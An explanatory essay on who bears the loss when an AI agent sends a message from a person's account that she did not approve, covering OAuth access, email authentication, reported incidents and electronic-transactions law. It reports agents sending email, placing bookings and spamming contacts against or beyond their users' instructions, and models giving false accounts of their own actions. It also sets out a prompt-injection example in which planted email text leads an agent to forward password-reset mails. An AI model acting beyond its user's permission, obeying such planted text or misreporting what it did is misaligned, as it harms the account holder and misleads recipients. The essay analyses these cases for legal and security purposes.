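# When institutions act on messages an AI agent sent from a person's account

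## How an AI agent sends a message in its user's name

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions, such as sending email, filling in forms or ordering payments. Many agents act from their users' accounts. When such an agent writes to an employer, a bank or a government office, the message arrives under the user's name, and the institution usually cannot tell whether the user wrote it, approved it or knew about it. If the institution acts on the message and the action is hard to undo, someone has to bear the loss.

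Law and computing use the word "agent" for different things. A legal agent is a person or company with power to affect someone else's legal relations, as when a manager signs a contract for her firm. An AI agent is a program. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, caution against treating the two as equivalent because software, unlike a human agent, doesn't agree to serve and can't be penalized for misconduct. The account holder is the person whose email, bank or government account the AI agent uses, and the recipient is the institution that receives the message and acts on it. A message is consequential if the recipient may act on it in a way that is hard or impossible to reverse, as with a resignation or a transfer order.

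### Tokens, passwords and browsers

People already let AI agents handle much of their correspondence. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes a common arrangement in which the agent reads all of the user's mail, decides what to ignore, drafts some replies for approval and sends others on its own. To do this, the agent needs access to the user's email account.

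The most orderly way for an agent to get access to a user's account is with an access token, a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. Many services issue tokens under the OAuth standard. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the standard, and a draft, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2025), revises it. Suppose a user wants an assistant to handle her Gmail. The assistant's software sends her browser to Google, which logs her in and shows her a consent screen listing the permissions the software is requesting. If she agrees, Google sends her browser back with a temporary code, which the software exchanges for an access token. The software then attaches the token to each request, and Google checks it before carrying out the request. The assistant never sees her password. Access tokens expire quickly,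 but Google can also issue a refresh token, which the software uses to get new access tokens without asking her again, until the refresh token lapses or she revokes the permission.

Each token has a scope, which limits what the software may do with it. Gmail has separate scopes for reading and sending mail, but none that allows drafting without sending. Its scope for drafts is described as "Manage drafts and send emails". If a user tells her assistant to draft but not send, she is relying on the assistant to comply, because Gmail will send whatever it submits. Microsoft has a permission for work and school accounts, *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, that lets an app create and edit messages but not send them. An app with only this permission cannot send mail, even if it misreads its instructions.

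In November 2026, *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) announced the general release of Google servers that connect AI agents to Gmail and Google's other office software. Google's terms will require AI agents to use these servers from 1 February 2027. In *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, Smith (2026) reviewed the Gmail server's list of tools and found that an agent can search mail, read it and create a draft, but cannot send, reply or forward unless its developer has "partner access" from Google. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported objections from business customers and developers that the controls could complicate building agents.

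The company that makes an assistant can also add its own check. In August 2026 Anthropic gave paying Claude users the option to have it send email from their Gmail accounts. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reported that Claude needs the user's approval by default. Users can turn this requirement off, but on business plans an administrator decides whether they may.

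A token can also remain valid after the task for which the user granted it. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys the shirt. The shopper had approved access that included checkout weeks earlier, so the retailer receives a valid token and fills the order. The instruction not to buy stays in the systems of the company that runs the agent.

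Sharing a password is a cruder method. The user gives the assistant her username and password, and it logs in as she would. Hardt and colleagues list several problems with this. The assistant has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets far broader access than the task needs, and the user cannot limit which data it can reach or for how long. She also cannot remove one program's access without changing the password, which locks out every other program that uses it. People may still share passwords because the method works on websites that issue no tokens.

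An agent can also work inside a browser or phone where the user is already logged in, reading the screen, moving the pointer and clicking. After a login, a website commonly recognises the browser by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores, and treats each later click as the user's until the session ends. The site shows no consent screen and issues no token with a narrower scope. Limits like those in Google's Gmail server do not stop an agent from clicking the Send button on the page. TechRadar has reported that Claude can enter users' passwords, if they permit it, and that Anthropic is bringing its Claude Cowork agent to the Chrome browser.

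### What the recipient sees

When an agent uses a token to send an email, the From line shows the account holder's address, just as it does when she sends one herself. The hidden routing lines may show that a program submitted the email, but ordinary mail programs leave such traces too. If the agent uses a bank's or agency's website, the institution will have a record of a correct password, or of clicks in a session that the account holder opened.

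Some newer products give the agent an identity separate from the user's. *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes agents that have their own Gmail accounts. *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (Google, 2026) describes separate identities for the automations that employees build in Workspace Studio. Administrators choose whether an action appears under the owner's name or the automation's, and the automation's name is the default. These identities help recipients only when the sender's side has adopted them, and a message that an assistant sends from its user's personal account has no such label.

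Email does come with a check on its sender, though the check answers a narrower question than a recipient might suppose. It has three parts, all of which concern the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign:

- Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server compares the list with the server that is delivering the message. SPF tests the return address in the delivery instructions, which may differ from the From line that a person reads.
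- Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature in the name of a domain, and the receiving server verifies it with a key that the domain's owner has published.
- Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) ties these results to the From line. A message passes if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the domain in the From line, either exactly or, under a looser setting, by belonging to the same organisation. The domain's owner can also publish a request about what receivers should do with messages that fail.

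If a fraudster sends an email from his own server with someone's Gmail address in the From line, the message fails authentication because his server is not on Google's list and he cannot produce Google's signature. A message that an AI assistant sends through that person's Gmail account passes, because it goes through Google's servers, which sign it as they would one the person had typed. A message from a thief who had broken into the account would pass for the same reason.

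The current DMARC standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), says that a pass indicates only that the domain's owner authorized the use of the domain for that message. Authenticating anything other than domains is outside the standard's scope, as is analyzing content. For a Gmail address, the domain's owner is Google. If an employer receives a resignation from a Gmail address with a DMARC pass, the pass is good evidence that the message came through Google's systems, but it is not evidence of who wrote the message or whether the account holder had seen it.

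Hardt and colleagues stress that OAuth authorizes access but does not itself authenticate the user. A valid OAuth token shows that somebody with control of the account once gave the software access, but not that the user is present or wants this particular action.

### How a message departs from what the user wanted

Most messages an agent sends may well be just what the account holder wanted. When one is not, the cause matters, because a rule that seems fair for one kind of failure can seem harsh for another.

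The agent may misread an instruction. No instruction covers everything, and Riedl and Desai call this problem under-specification and find it in both law and computer science. In their example, you ask a person to send a document by overnight mail but don't name a courier. The law gives a human agent implied authority to do what he reasonably understands the task to require, so he may pick one. An AI agent also has to fill such gaps, and can do it badly. A user who has just completed a report might write "tell my manager I'm finished", and the agent might send a resignation.

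An agent may also understand the task and go beyond it. Luitel's shopper gave an unambiguous instruction, and the agent placed the order anyway. Riedl and Desai call cases in which an AI agent exceeds its user's wishes the "errant tool problem", and they mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs. A purchase like that can be hard to classify as misreading or overstepping, because users who ask for groceries seldom set a maximum price for each item.

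A stranger can manipulate an agent by planting instructions in an email. The language model receives both its user's instructions and the contents of her inbox as text, so it may follow the stranger's instructions. *Agentic Email* uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes this dangerous: untrusted content, sensitive information and a means of communicating with the outside. An agent with full use of an email account has all three. In Willison's example, a stranger emails the assistant and asks it to forward its user's password-reset emails and then delete them from her inbox, which would let the stranger take over her other accounts. *Agentic Email* also describes a more cautious but far less capable agent, which can only read mail, has no internet connection, and puts its proposed replies in a plain text file for a person to review.

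That design also depends on the user reading the draft. A user who skims it and presses Send has outwardly approved the message, even if it commits her to something she never intended. People signed letters without reading them long before AI agents existed, so the legal treatment of this kind of failure is the most familiar. It is also the kind in which the user has the weakest complaint against anyone else.

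The recipient generally cannot tell whether the agent misread its user, overstepped, followed text planted by a stranger, or only prepared a draft that the user sent unread. In each case, the same words arrive from the same account.

### Dana's three messages

In an invented case, Dana has an AI assistant that can use her Gmail through a token, her bank's website through a browser where she has logged in, and her benefits agency's website with her password. She hasn't decided whether to accept a job offer, move some savings, or file an appeal over her benefits. She asks the assistant to draft a message about each and tells it not to send anything, but it sends all three.

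- Her employer receives a resignation from the email address that it has on file for her. It accepts the same afternoon and offers her post to someone else.
- Her bank receives an order to transfer $40,000. It makes the transfer, and the payee moves the money on.
- The benefits agency receives a withdrawal of her appeal on the last day for appealing. It closes the file. Dana finds out the next morning, when it is too late to appeal again.

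Dana can produce the conversation in which she told the assistant not to send. Each recipient has a message that came from her account, through access she had granted. These records are all accurate, but they do not settle the matter. Luitel reaches the same impasse in the shirt example, and points out that records can fail in the same way when an agent moves $40,000 or submits a benefits appeal. One proposed remedy is signed delegation records, which would let a recipient check an agent's limits before acting.

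In this case, the assistant went beyond its task. The cause could easily have been different, and the recipients would be in the same position. Dana might have written "let's get these out of the way today", and the assistant might have taken that as permission to send. An email in her inbox might have contained hidden instructions for the assistant to submit whatever was waiting. Or Dana might have clicked "approve" three times while on the phone.

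The assistant cannot compensate anyone for a loss. Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent who spends $150 when his principal, the person he acts for, allowed him $100 may have to pay the $50 difference. A program has no such liability, so the loss must fall on Dana, the institution that acted, or perhaps the company that supplied the assistant.

People disagree about who should bear that loss and who should have prevented it. On the strictest view, any message sent from Dana's account binds her because she chose to let software use it. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a message binds her if her own words or conduct gave the recipient reason to believe she had authorized it. Others hold that a message counts as Dana's act only if she meant it. Still others would make the institution bear the loss unless it checked that the message was really hers before acting on it. One proposal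 for preventing such losses is to attach proof to each message of which agent sent it and what the account holder had allowed. Another is to have a person confirm every consequential message before it takes effect.

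## Recorded cases and what the recipients did

The best-known real incidents are milder than Dana's. Journalists have mostly written about the user and the assistant. They seldom identify the recipient or explain whether it knew that software had contacted it, though a lawyer would look for those facts first.

### An email and a restaurant booking

Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, had connected her email account to Instinct, a personal assistant made by Spear Street Technology. Instinct was still in private testing in August 2026. In a post that Captain Compliance reproduces, Stanton wrote that Instinct "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". She told the assistant it had broken her trust, and she disconnected her email. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* gives the date as 21 August 2026.

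The database entry does not identify the recipient or mention any reply. It also does not describe what Stanton had asked Instinct to do, so it is unclear whether the assistant misread an instruction or went beyond one. Disconnecting the account prevented more emails but could not undo the one already sent.

This is still the best-supported of the incidents. Stanton described it herself, under her own name, and the database records no denial from Spear Street, which said it had made changes to prevent some actions. But the entry rests on a single TechCrunch report, and later write-ups add little. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* cites the same report. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, refers to "emails", although Stanton described only one.

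The two databases also differ on whether anything harmful happened. The OECD's monitor classifies the Instinct reports as a hazard, meaning harm is plausible but undocumented. The AI Incident Database lists Stanton among the people allegedly harmed. Both classifications are defensible, since she lost control of her account for one message and apparently lost nothing else. The case is of limited use in deciding who should bear a loss, because none was evident.

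Jason Yeh, also an investor, asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, and it booked a table. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, cites a Forbes report that this left him with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. Vogel's article is an opinion piece that gives the Forbes report second-hand. Miriam Vogel heads EqualAI, an organisation that promotes AI governance.

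Yeh's case closely resembles Luitel's imagined shirt purchase, in which the user asked the agent to look, but it bought one. The restaurant presumably had no reason to doubt the booking. Cancelling released the table but did not remove the fee. Vogel mentions no refund from the restaurant or Spear Street, so the account holder apparently bore the loss.

The restaurant's position was also unusually simple, because a cancellation fee, set in advance, roughly compensates a restaurant for holding a table it could have given to someone else. An employer that has offered a resigning worker's job to another person has no such fee to charge.

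### A reported email to the FBI

In September 2026 a story spread that ChatGPT had emailed the US Federal Bureau of Investigation from a user's Gmail account without permission. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) traced its spread to Katie Miller's 20 September post on X, which showed screenshots of a Reddit discussion and drew more than 8.2 million views. Miller said the Reddit user was "freaking out" because ChatGPT had sent the email unprompted.

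The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT stating that it had searched the connected account and sent an email, but IBTimes UK found no independent evidence that the email went out. Such a statement is poor evidence, because language models sometimes give false accounts of their own actions. A copy in the account's Sent folder would be much better evidence, and confirmation from the FBI would be better still. Without either, the story can't show how a law enforcement agency handles such a message.

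If the email was real, it could be more serious than Stanton's. An agency that receives an accusation or a confession may open an inquiry, and a second email saying "my assistant sent that" would not necessarily close it, because the agency would have to decide which of two messages from the same address to believe.

### A disputed insurance claim

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can connect to email and messaging services. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for the Casualty Actuarial Society, Li mentions a reported incident in which an OpenClaw agent escalated a dispute with an insurance company and the insurer reopened an investigation. In the story as it circulated in early 2026, the insurer was Lemonade and the dispute was over a rejected claim.

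The insurer apparently changed course after an agent contacted it, but weak evidence limits the value of this case. Li does not name the insurer, and his footnote leads only to a blog post by Privacy.com, a payments company. Neither his account nor the footnote includes the email, the user's instruction or a statement from the insurer, so it is unclear whether the insurer knew it was dealing with software or whether the email caused the change. Insurers also reopen claims after ordinary customer complaints.

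Even on the most generous reading, the insurer did nothing irreversible, because it could still finish the new investigation and reject the claim again. The user had little reason to disown a message that helped him. If he accepted the benefit knowing how it had come about, the law might treat the email as his through ratification, the later acceptance of an unauthorized act. Accidents that turn out well are unlikely to end up in court, so disputes will give a skewed picture of how often agents send unapproved messages.

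Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reported another OpenClaw incident, in which Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave the agent access to iMessage. It sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. Few people would mistake that for normal correspondence, but a single, well-written resignation would not alert its reader in the same way.

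### A telephone call to a bank

Vogel also mentions an agent that called a bank "without authorization to file a complaint". She places the incident among reports from major financial institutions in October 2026, but names neither the bank nor the customer and does not say what the bank did with the complaint.

In *Scoop*, an Axios report published nine days before Vogel's article, Mills (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that some banks had tracked agents contacting call centers or appearing to act independently of their users' instructions. She does not mention a complaint. Her report makes Vogel's example plausible but does not confirm it.

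The word "authorization" is also ambiguous. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so a bank may call an agent unauthorized even when the customer willingly gave it a password. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that this would explain many of the cases. Vogel's caller may have had no permission from the customer, or it may have had the customer's permission but not the bank's. Only in the first case would the complaint have been made without the customer's approval.

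The bank may not have known whether the user was directing the agent. Many banks cannot tell, according to Mills's sources. One executive said that it was hard to distinguish an agent with a user's authorization from one that had "gone rogue". Morgan Stanley, which has begun blocking outside agents, told Mills that it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, but it may have failed to recognize them.

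Somebody evidently recognised that software had made the call, since the incident would not otherwise have been reported. That puts the bank in a better position than Dana's employer, but recognising an agent solves only part of the problem. Similarly, an agent reportedly wrote to an embassy and signed as an AI. The embassy's staff would know from the signature that an AI had written to them, but not whether a person had approved the message.

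### Public comments under real people's names

During a public consultation, California's South Coast air regulator received AI-generated comments that carried the names of real people. This is the closest precedent for Dana's benefits appeal, but the two cases have important legal differences.

Someone can file a comment under another person's name with only the name and perhaps an address, and the person named may never have used an AI agent. Dana, by contrast, chose an assistant and gave it her password. Anyone who argues that she should bear the loss will start from that choice, but the same argument can't be made against a stranger whose name appears on a comment.

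The effects also differ. False comments mainly harm the consultation. Each one adds a little weight to one side, and the agency can discard it without changing anyone's legal rights. The withdrawal of Dana's appeal mainly harms Dana, the account holder, because it ends her claim.

An agency can also check a suspicious comment by contacting the person named on it, who can deny having written it. But if the benefits agency emailed Dana to ask whether she wanted to withdraw, her assistant could read and answer the email, so the agency would need to reach her some other way.

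### How many incidents there are

The security firm Manifold launched a public record of AI agent incidents in October 2026. According to Vogel, the record lists 59 incidents since July 2025, of which 42 came to light in the most recent four months. The median incident took 70 days to come to light. Security controls detected 11 of the 59, or about 19%.

These figures cover agent incidents of all kinds, and Vogel gives no separate figure for messages. They therefore cannot show how often agents write to institutions without approval, or how often institutions act on those messages. The rise in the last four months may reflect more failures, wider use of agents, or closer attention from journalists.

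The 70-day median is probably too low for all incidents, because it includes only those that were disclosed. An incident that has stayed hidden for a year is not yet in the record. But the median may be too high for messages like Dana's, because an employer that accepts a resignation will normally reply, and she will then learn of it quickly. A complaint or a withdrawn application might go unnoticed for much longer.

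The low detection figure needs similar care. Security controls look for signs such as malicious software or a login from an unfamiliar place, and an agent that sends an unwanted email through access its user granted may produce neither. Manifold also has a commercial interest in finding that existing controls miss most incidents. SiliconANGLE's *Manifold raises $8M to secure autonomous AI agents on enterprise endpoints* (2026) describes the company's product as a platform that monitors what agents do on companies' computers.

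*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That is more than three times Manifold's figure, which suggests that the two companies use different criteria for what to include. Another security company's report, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, separates harm that a real party suffered from harm that a researcher showed to be possible, which a simple total can mix. A useful count of agent-sent messages would also need to separate messages that a recipient acted on from those it merely received.

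These totals can't be converted into a rate because nobody has published how many messages agents send, though the number is likely to be large. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that Meta's agent system Muse, released in September, quickly passed four million users. If the record were nearly complete, fifty-nine incidents would be very few for use on that scale.

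Other cases have probably gone unrecorded. Matias and Zhang recall that after one of OpenAI's security tests compromised another AI company's systems in the summer of 2026, developers soon identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The developers found these incidents because they had a reason to look, but an employer that receives a normal-looking resignation has no such reason. This is part of Matias and Zhang's case for independent incident reporting.

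### Whether a court has decided such a case

It is unclear whether any court or employment tribunal has decided a case in which a recipient acted irreversibly on a message that an agent sent without the account holder's approval. Li, who reviews the law for insurers, cites no such ruling, but that is weak evidence that none exists. Many disputes settle, some tribunals publish only part of their work, and a judge might treat the case as an ordinary dispute over a resignation and the software as a detail.

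The rulings that writers do cite concern other situations. Li cites a California case against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants. In July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be directly liable for discrimination as an agent of the employers that used its software. WitnessAI's *Agentic AI security incidents* (2026) reviews seven incidents and finds one formal ruling with financial damages, apparently in a case about a company's liability to its customers. In such cases, outsiders complain about a business's use of an AI system on them. In Dana's situation, the institution is the outsider, and it wants to rely on what the system sent.

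Li nevertheless regards the basic principle as settled, writing that AI agents are tools and that the law attributes their actions to their owners. Vogel disagrees, at least about permission, and writes that the meaning of authorization is still unsettled for acts that software carries out. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, on a similar worry. In June 2026, he questioned whether there was enough "legal certainty" about payments that go wrong because of an agent.

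Li's principle is strongest where an agent has injured someone. If Dana's assistant had damaged her employer's files, few people would object to holding her, rather than the program, responsible. Whether she has resigned is a different question, because the employer is claiming that she performed a legal act and is not seeking compensation for an injury. Li overlooks this difference in a hypothetical case where an insurance claims adjuster's agent misreads a shared inbox and sends the wrong claimant a settlement offer. Li describes the offer as "legally binding", but a court would have to decide whether it binds anyone.

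A court would also need evidence of what happened, and real users may have less of it than Dana, who saved her conversation with her assistant. Li writes that the audit trail is thin and that the same agent may behave differently each time. Vogel reports a similar problem from a simulated crisis that EqualAI ran for senior executives. The fictional company's records were too sparse to reconstruct what its agent had done, and its contracts with suppliers did not specify who was responsible for the agent's mistakes. A user with such sparse records would have little evidence to dispute the message in the recipient's files.

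## The view that the account holder is bound by what the agent sends

On the strictest view, all three messages bind Dana because the assistant is a tool and she chose to use it. If she had scheduled an email and forgotten to cancel it, the email would still bind her, and nobody would consider the mail program's intentions. She benefits from the time the assistant saves her, so she should also answer for what it sends.

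The argument also rests on recipients' need to rely on the messages they receive. A supplier that receives an order from a customer's stock-control program can't tell whether anybody read it, and the customer bought the program so that nobody would have to. If the customer could disown every order that no person had read, it could keep the ones that turned out well and reject the others at the supplier's expense. The supplier would soon have to phone to confirm each order. Dana's employer is in a similar position because it can't see what she told her assistant. She also had options that her employer lacked, such as choosing an assistant that can't send email.

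### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The main US statute behind this view is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for states to enact. Every state except New York has done so, according to the law firm Proskauer. The commissioners write in their introductory note that the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a person reviewed the transaction. But they also write there that other law decides whether a record is attributable to a person. The act's operative sections fit this second statement better.

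UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual". Dana's assistant fits this definition because it sent three messages she had not seen. If she had clicked "approve" on each one while on the phone, an individual would have acted, and her employer could treat the messages as hers without relying on the rules for electronic agents. The commissioners call an electronic agent a tool and reason that whoever uses it is responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own. They assumed that programs would stay within their preset programming. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. A court might confirm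 that the definition covers modern AI agents, or decide that the comparison with a tool no longer fits.

UETA applies only to transactions, meaning dealings between two or more persons in business, commercial or governmental affairs, so it doesn't cover one-sided acts such as making a will. It probably does cover a resignation, even though an employee usually needs nobody's consent to leave, because the commissioners treat notices under a contract as part of the transaction. UETA excludes the payment articles of the Uniform Commercial Code, and separate rules govern most of the dispute over Dana's $40,000.

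Under section 5, both parties must have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer agreement from their conduct. The commissioners give the example of Joe, who hands out a business card with his email address. A recipient may reasonably infer that Joe will do business by email, but not necessarily that he will use email for anything else. Dana's employer has her Gmail address on file. If she has used it to request leave and return signed forms, a court could well find an agreement broad enough to cover a resignation. If the employer has only ever sent payslips to it, she has a better argument that she made no such agreement. Even if she won that argument, a court could still give effect to the email under law outside UETA.

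Section 9 deals with attribution, the legal step of treating a message as a particular person's act. An electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the commissioners explain that a person's acts include those of her electronic agent. They give three examples of purchase orders:

- The buyer types the order.
- An employee types it with the buyer's authority.
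- The buyer's computer issues it when stock information falls within set parameters.

In all three, the buyer had arranged for the order to go out. The commissioners give no example of an employee without authority or a computer that ignored its parameters, and Dana can argue that her assistant resembles those cases. Her employer can reply that the comment attributes a tool's actions to its user without any such condition, and that the commissioners wanted to stop people from attributing a record to the machine. The employer's reading fits the wording better, but the examples give Dana's argument some support.

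Even if the resignation is attributable to Dana, it may not have ended her employment. Under section 9 of UETA, the effect of a record depends on the surrounding circumstances, any agreement between the parties and other law. A correct password or a DMARC pass helps to prove attribution, but neither creates a presumption of it under UETA.

Section 14 gives the strongest support for the view that Dana is bound. Under it, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", and an electronic agent can also form one with a human being. The commissioners add that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that this assumes the programmer and the user want roughly the same thing. A developer might program a shopping agent to favour a retailer whose prices are not the best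 for the user. Dana's difficulty is different, since she told her assistant not to send and nobody seems to have programmed it to disobey. The commissioners would rely on her use of the machine to establish her intention, but that use included the instruction it ignored. Section 14 also covers only the formation of contracts, and a resignation ends one.

Congress passed a federal counterpart, the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (E-SIGN), in 2000. It prevents a court from refusing effect to a contract or other record solely because an electronic agent helped to create or deliver it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". An employer that relies on E-SIGN must therefore establish attribution in some other way. Dana cannot argue that her resignation is void merely because software sent it, but she can still argue that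 the software's act was not hers.

### The right to undo an error

UETA gives individuals a limited right to undo an electronic mistake. Under section 10(2), a person may avoid the effect of a record that resulted from her own error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The right applies only if that electronic agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also notify the other side promptly and return or destroy, as instructed, anything she received, and she must not have benefited from it. The standard case is a shopper who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website that has no confirmation page.

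Several commentators think the rule also protects people from their own agents. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, tell companies that supply shopping agents that a customer can reverse a transaction if the agent offered no way to prevent or correct the error, and that no disclaimer can remove this right. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* similarly describes individuals as able to avoid transactions made by such agents. On this reading, someone whose agent bought 100 mugs instead of one could return them if the agent never asked her to confirm.

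The reading has some basis in the text. A user's assistant usually runs on a company's servers, so one could call it the electronic agent of another person, the company. If Dana had written "let's get these out of the way today", she might have made an error in dealing with that agent.

The rest of the section makes the broad reading hard to accept. The individual has to tell "the other person" that she did not intend to be bound by the record that person received. That person must be the seller or employer, since the company behind the assistant is not relying on the message. In their comments, the commissioners limit the rule to human error in dealing with the electronic agent "of the other party", and class an error by an electronic agent as a "system error" covered by other provisions. They also explain that the rule is meant to encourage a business that deals through a machine to add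 a confirmation screen. Dana's employer has no control over her assistant's screens, yet under the broad reading it would lose its right to rely on her email because a software company had left out a confirmation screen.

The wording varies by state. The Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error* keeps "another person", but the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* refer to the electronic agent "of a person", which could include the individual's own agent. Even in Maine, the individual must have made the error. Maryland has a separate defence for consumers, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Electronic error*, which covers an error in a message that a consumer created using an information processing system. This defence does not mention another person's agent, so it fits a mistake by the consumer's own software better. It still requires an automated transaction, and a consumer whose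 assistant composed the message would have to show that she had "created" it.

Dana has other possibilities under section 10. The commissioners say the section covers a case where a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own computer changes the order to 1,000. If the two sides had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the problem, and only the seller failed to follow it, the buyer can avoid the changed order. A telephone call to confirm the sender's identity can be such a procedure. If Dana's contract required the personnel office to call anyone who resigned by email, and the office didn't call, she would have a respectable argument under section 10(1). The employer would answer that the email the assistant wrote did not change in transmission.

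If the parties have not agreed on a procedure, section 10 leaves the matter to their contract and other law, including the law of mistake. Under the usual American rule, as Stern and Greenwood summarise it, a mistaken party can escape a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and had a material effect that harmed her, and if she did not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be unconscionable. In their example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. A note to the French hotel mentioning the Texas conference might give the hotel reason to know of the mistake. Dana's employer received no such clue. Stern and Greenwood also ask, without answering, whether agents are so well known for ignoring instructions that anyone who uses one accepts the risk. If courts decide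 that they are, the law of mistake will rarely help an account holder.

### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Like UETA, it has no force until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide that discusses AI, including systems that can give different outputs for the same input. The guide also notes that people often use systems that someone else operates and that they have limited control over.

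Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". Dana could say that she used the assistant only for drafting, never for sending. But under the same article a court may not refuse to attribute an action solely because the outcome was unexpected, and the guide directs it to look for the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Dana deployed the assistant, and although the company that supplied it may have controlled more of the settings, it had no stake in whether she kept her job. A court would probably attribute the message to her.

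UNCITRAL separates this step from the question of who bears the consequences. Article 8, an optional provision, prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. UNCITRAL intends this to cover programming errors, interference by third parties, and surprising output from a system that is working as designed. It could therefore apply to an agent that followed a stranger's planted instructions.

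Article 8 would help the account holder when a message looks wrong, as with the flood of messages from Chris Boyd's agent. Dana's resignation looked normal, so she would fail the second condition even if she met the first. The provision therefore offers the least protection when a message looks normal, which is when recipients are most likely to act on it.

The model law covers the termination of a contract, so it fits a resignation better than section 14 of UETA does. It leaves consumer protection law in place.

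### Companies held to their own systems

Courts held companies to the output of their computers long before language models. One example is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit. Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed when, at about 12:45 one morning in October 1969, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque to renew the policy and told State Farm's local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident, and State Farm's computer issued a notice that reinstated the policy from 12:01 that morning, before the accident. State Farm blamed the computer. The court answered that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and held the company to the reinstated policy.

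That sentence supports the tool view, but the court decided the case on the narrower ground that State Farm had waived its right to refuse cover, and a waiver requires knowledge of the facts. The Tenth Circuit stressed that several employees, including a claims superintendent, knew about the accident before the notice went out. They could have stopped the notice or corrected it quickly, yet State Farm waited more than a month to tell Bockhorst that he was not covered. Dana did not learn of her resignation until the next morning. If she had let a month pass after finding out, *Bockhorst* would be a much better precedent for her employer.

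In the more recent case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had indicated that a customer could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but another page on the website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website.

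Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care over the accuracy of its chatbot's statements and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on one. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract on the airline's behalf. Under that approach, Dana might keep her job but owe her employer the cost of a wasted job advertisement, if she had a duty to take care and broke it. However, the case is a small-claims decision, and the tribunal based the airline's duty on its commercial relationship with a customer.

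Both losing parties were companies that used their own systems to deal with the public. They could test those systems, decide what information to feed them and spread the cost of errors over many customers. Dana subscribed to a service that she cannot inspect. Proskauer notes that suppliers of early AI devices disclaimed responsibility for what their products did and asked users to cover claims arising from use of the products. If Dana's supplier has similar terms and they are enforceable, a rule that binds her to the message will usually leave the loss with her.

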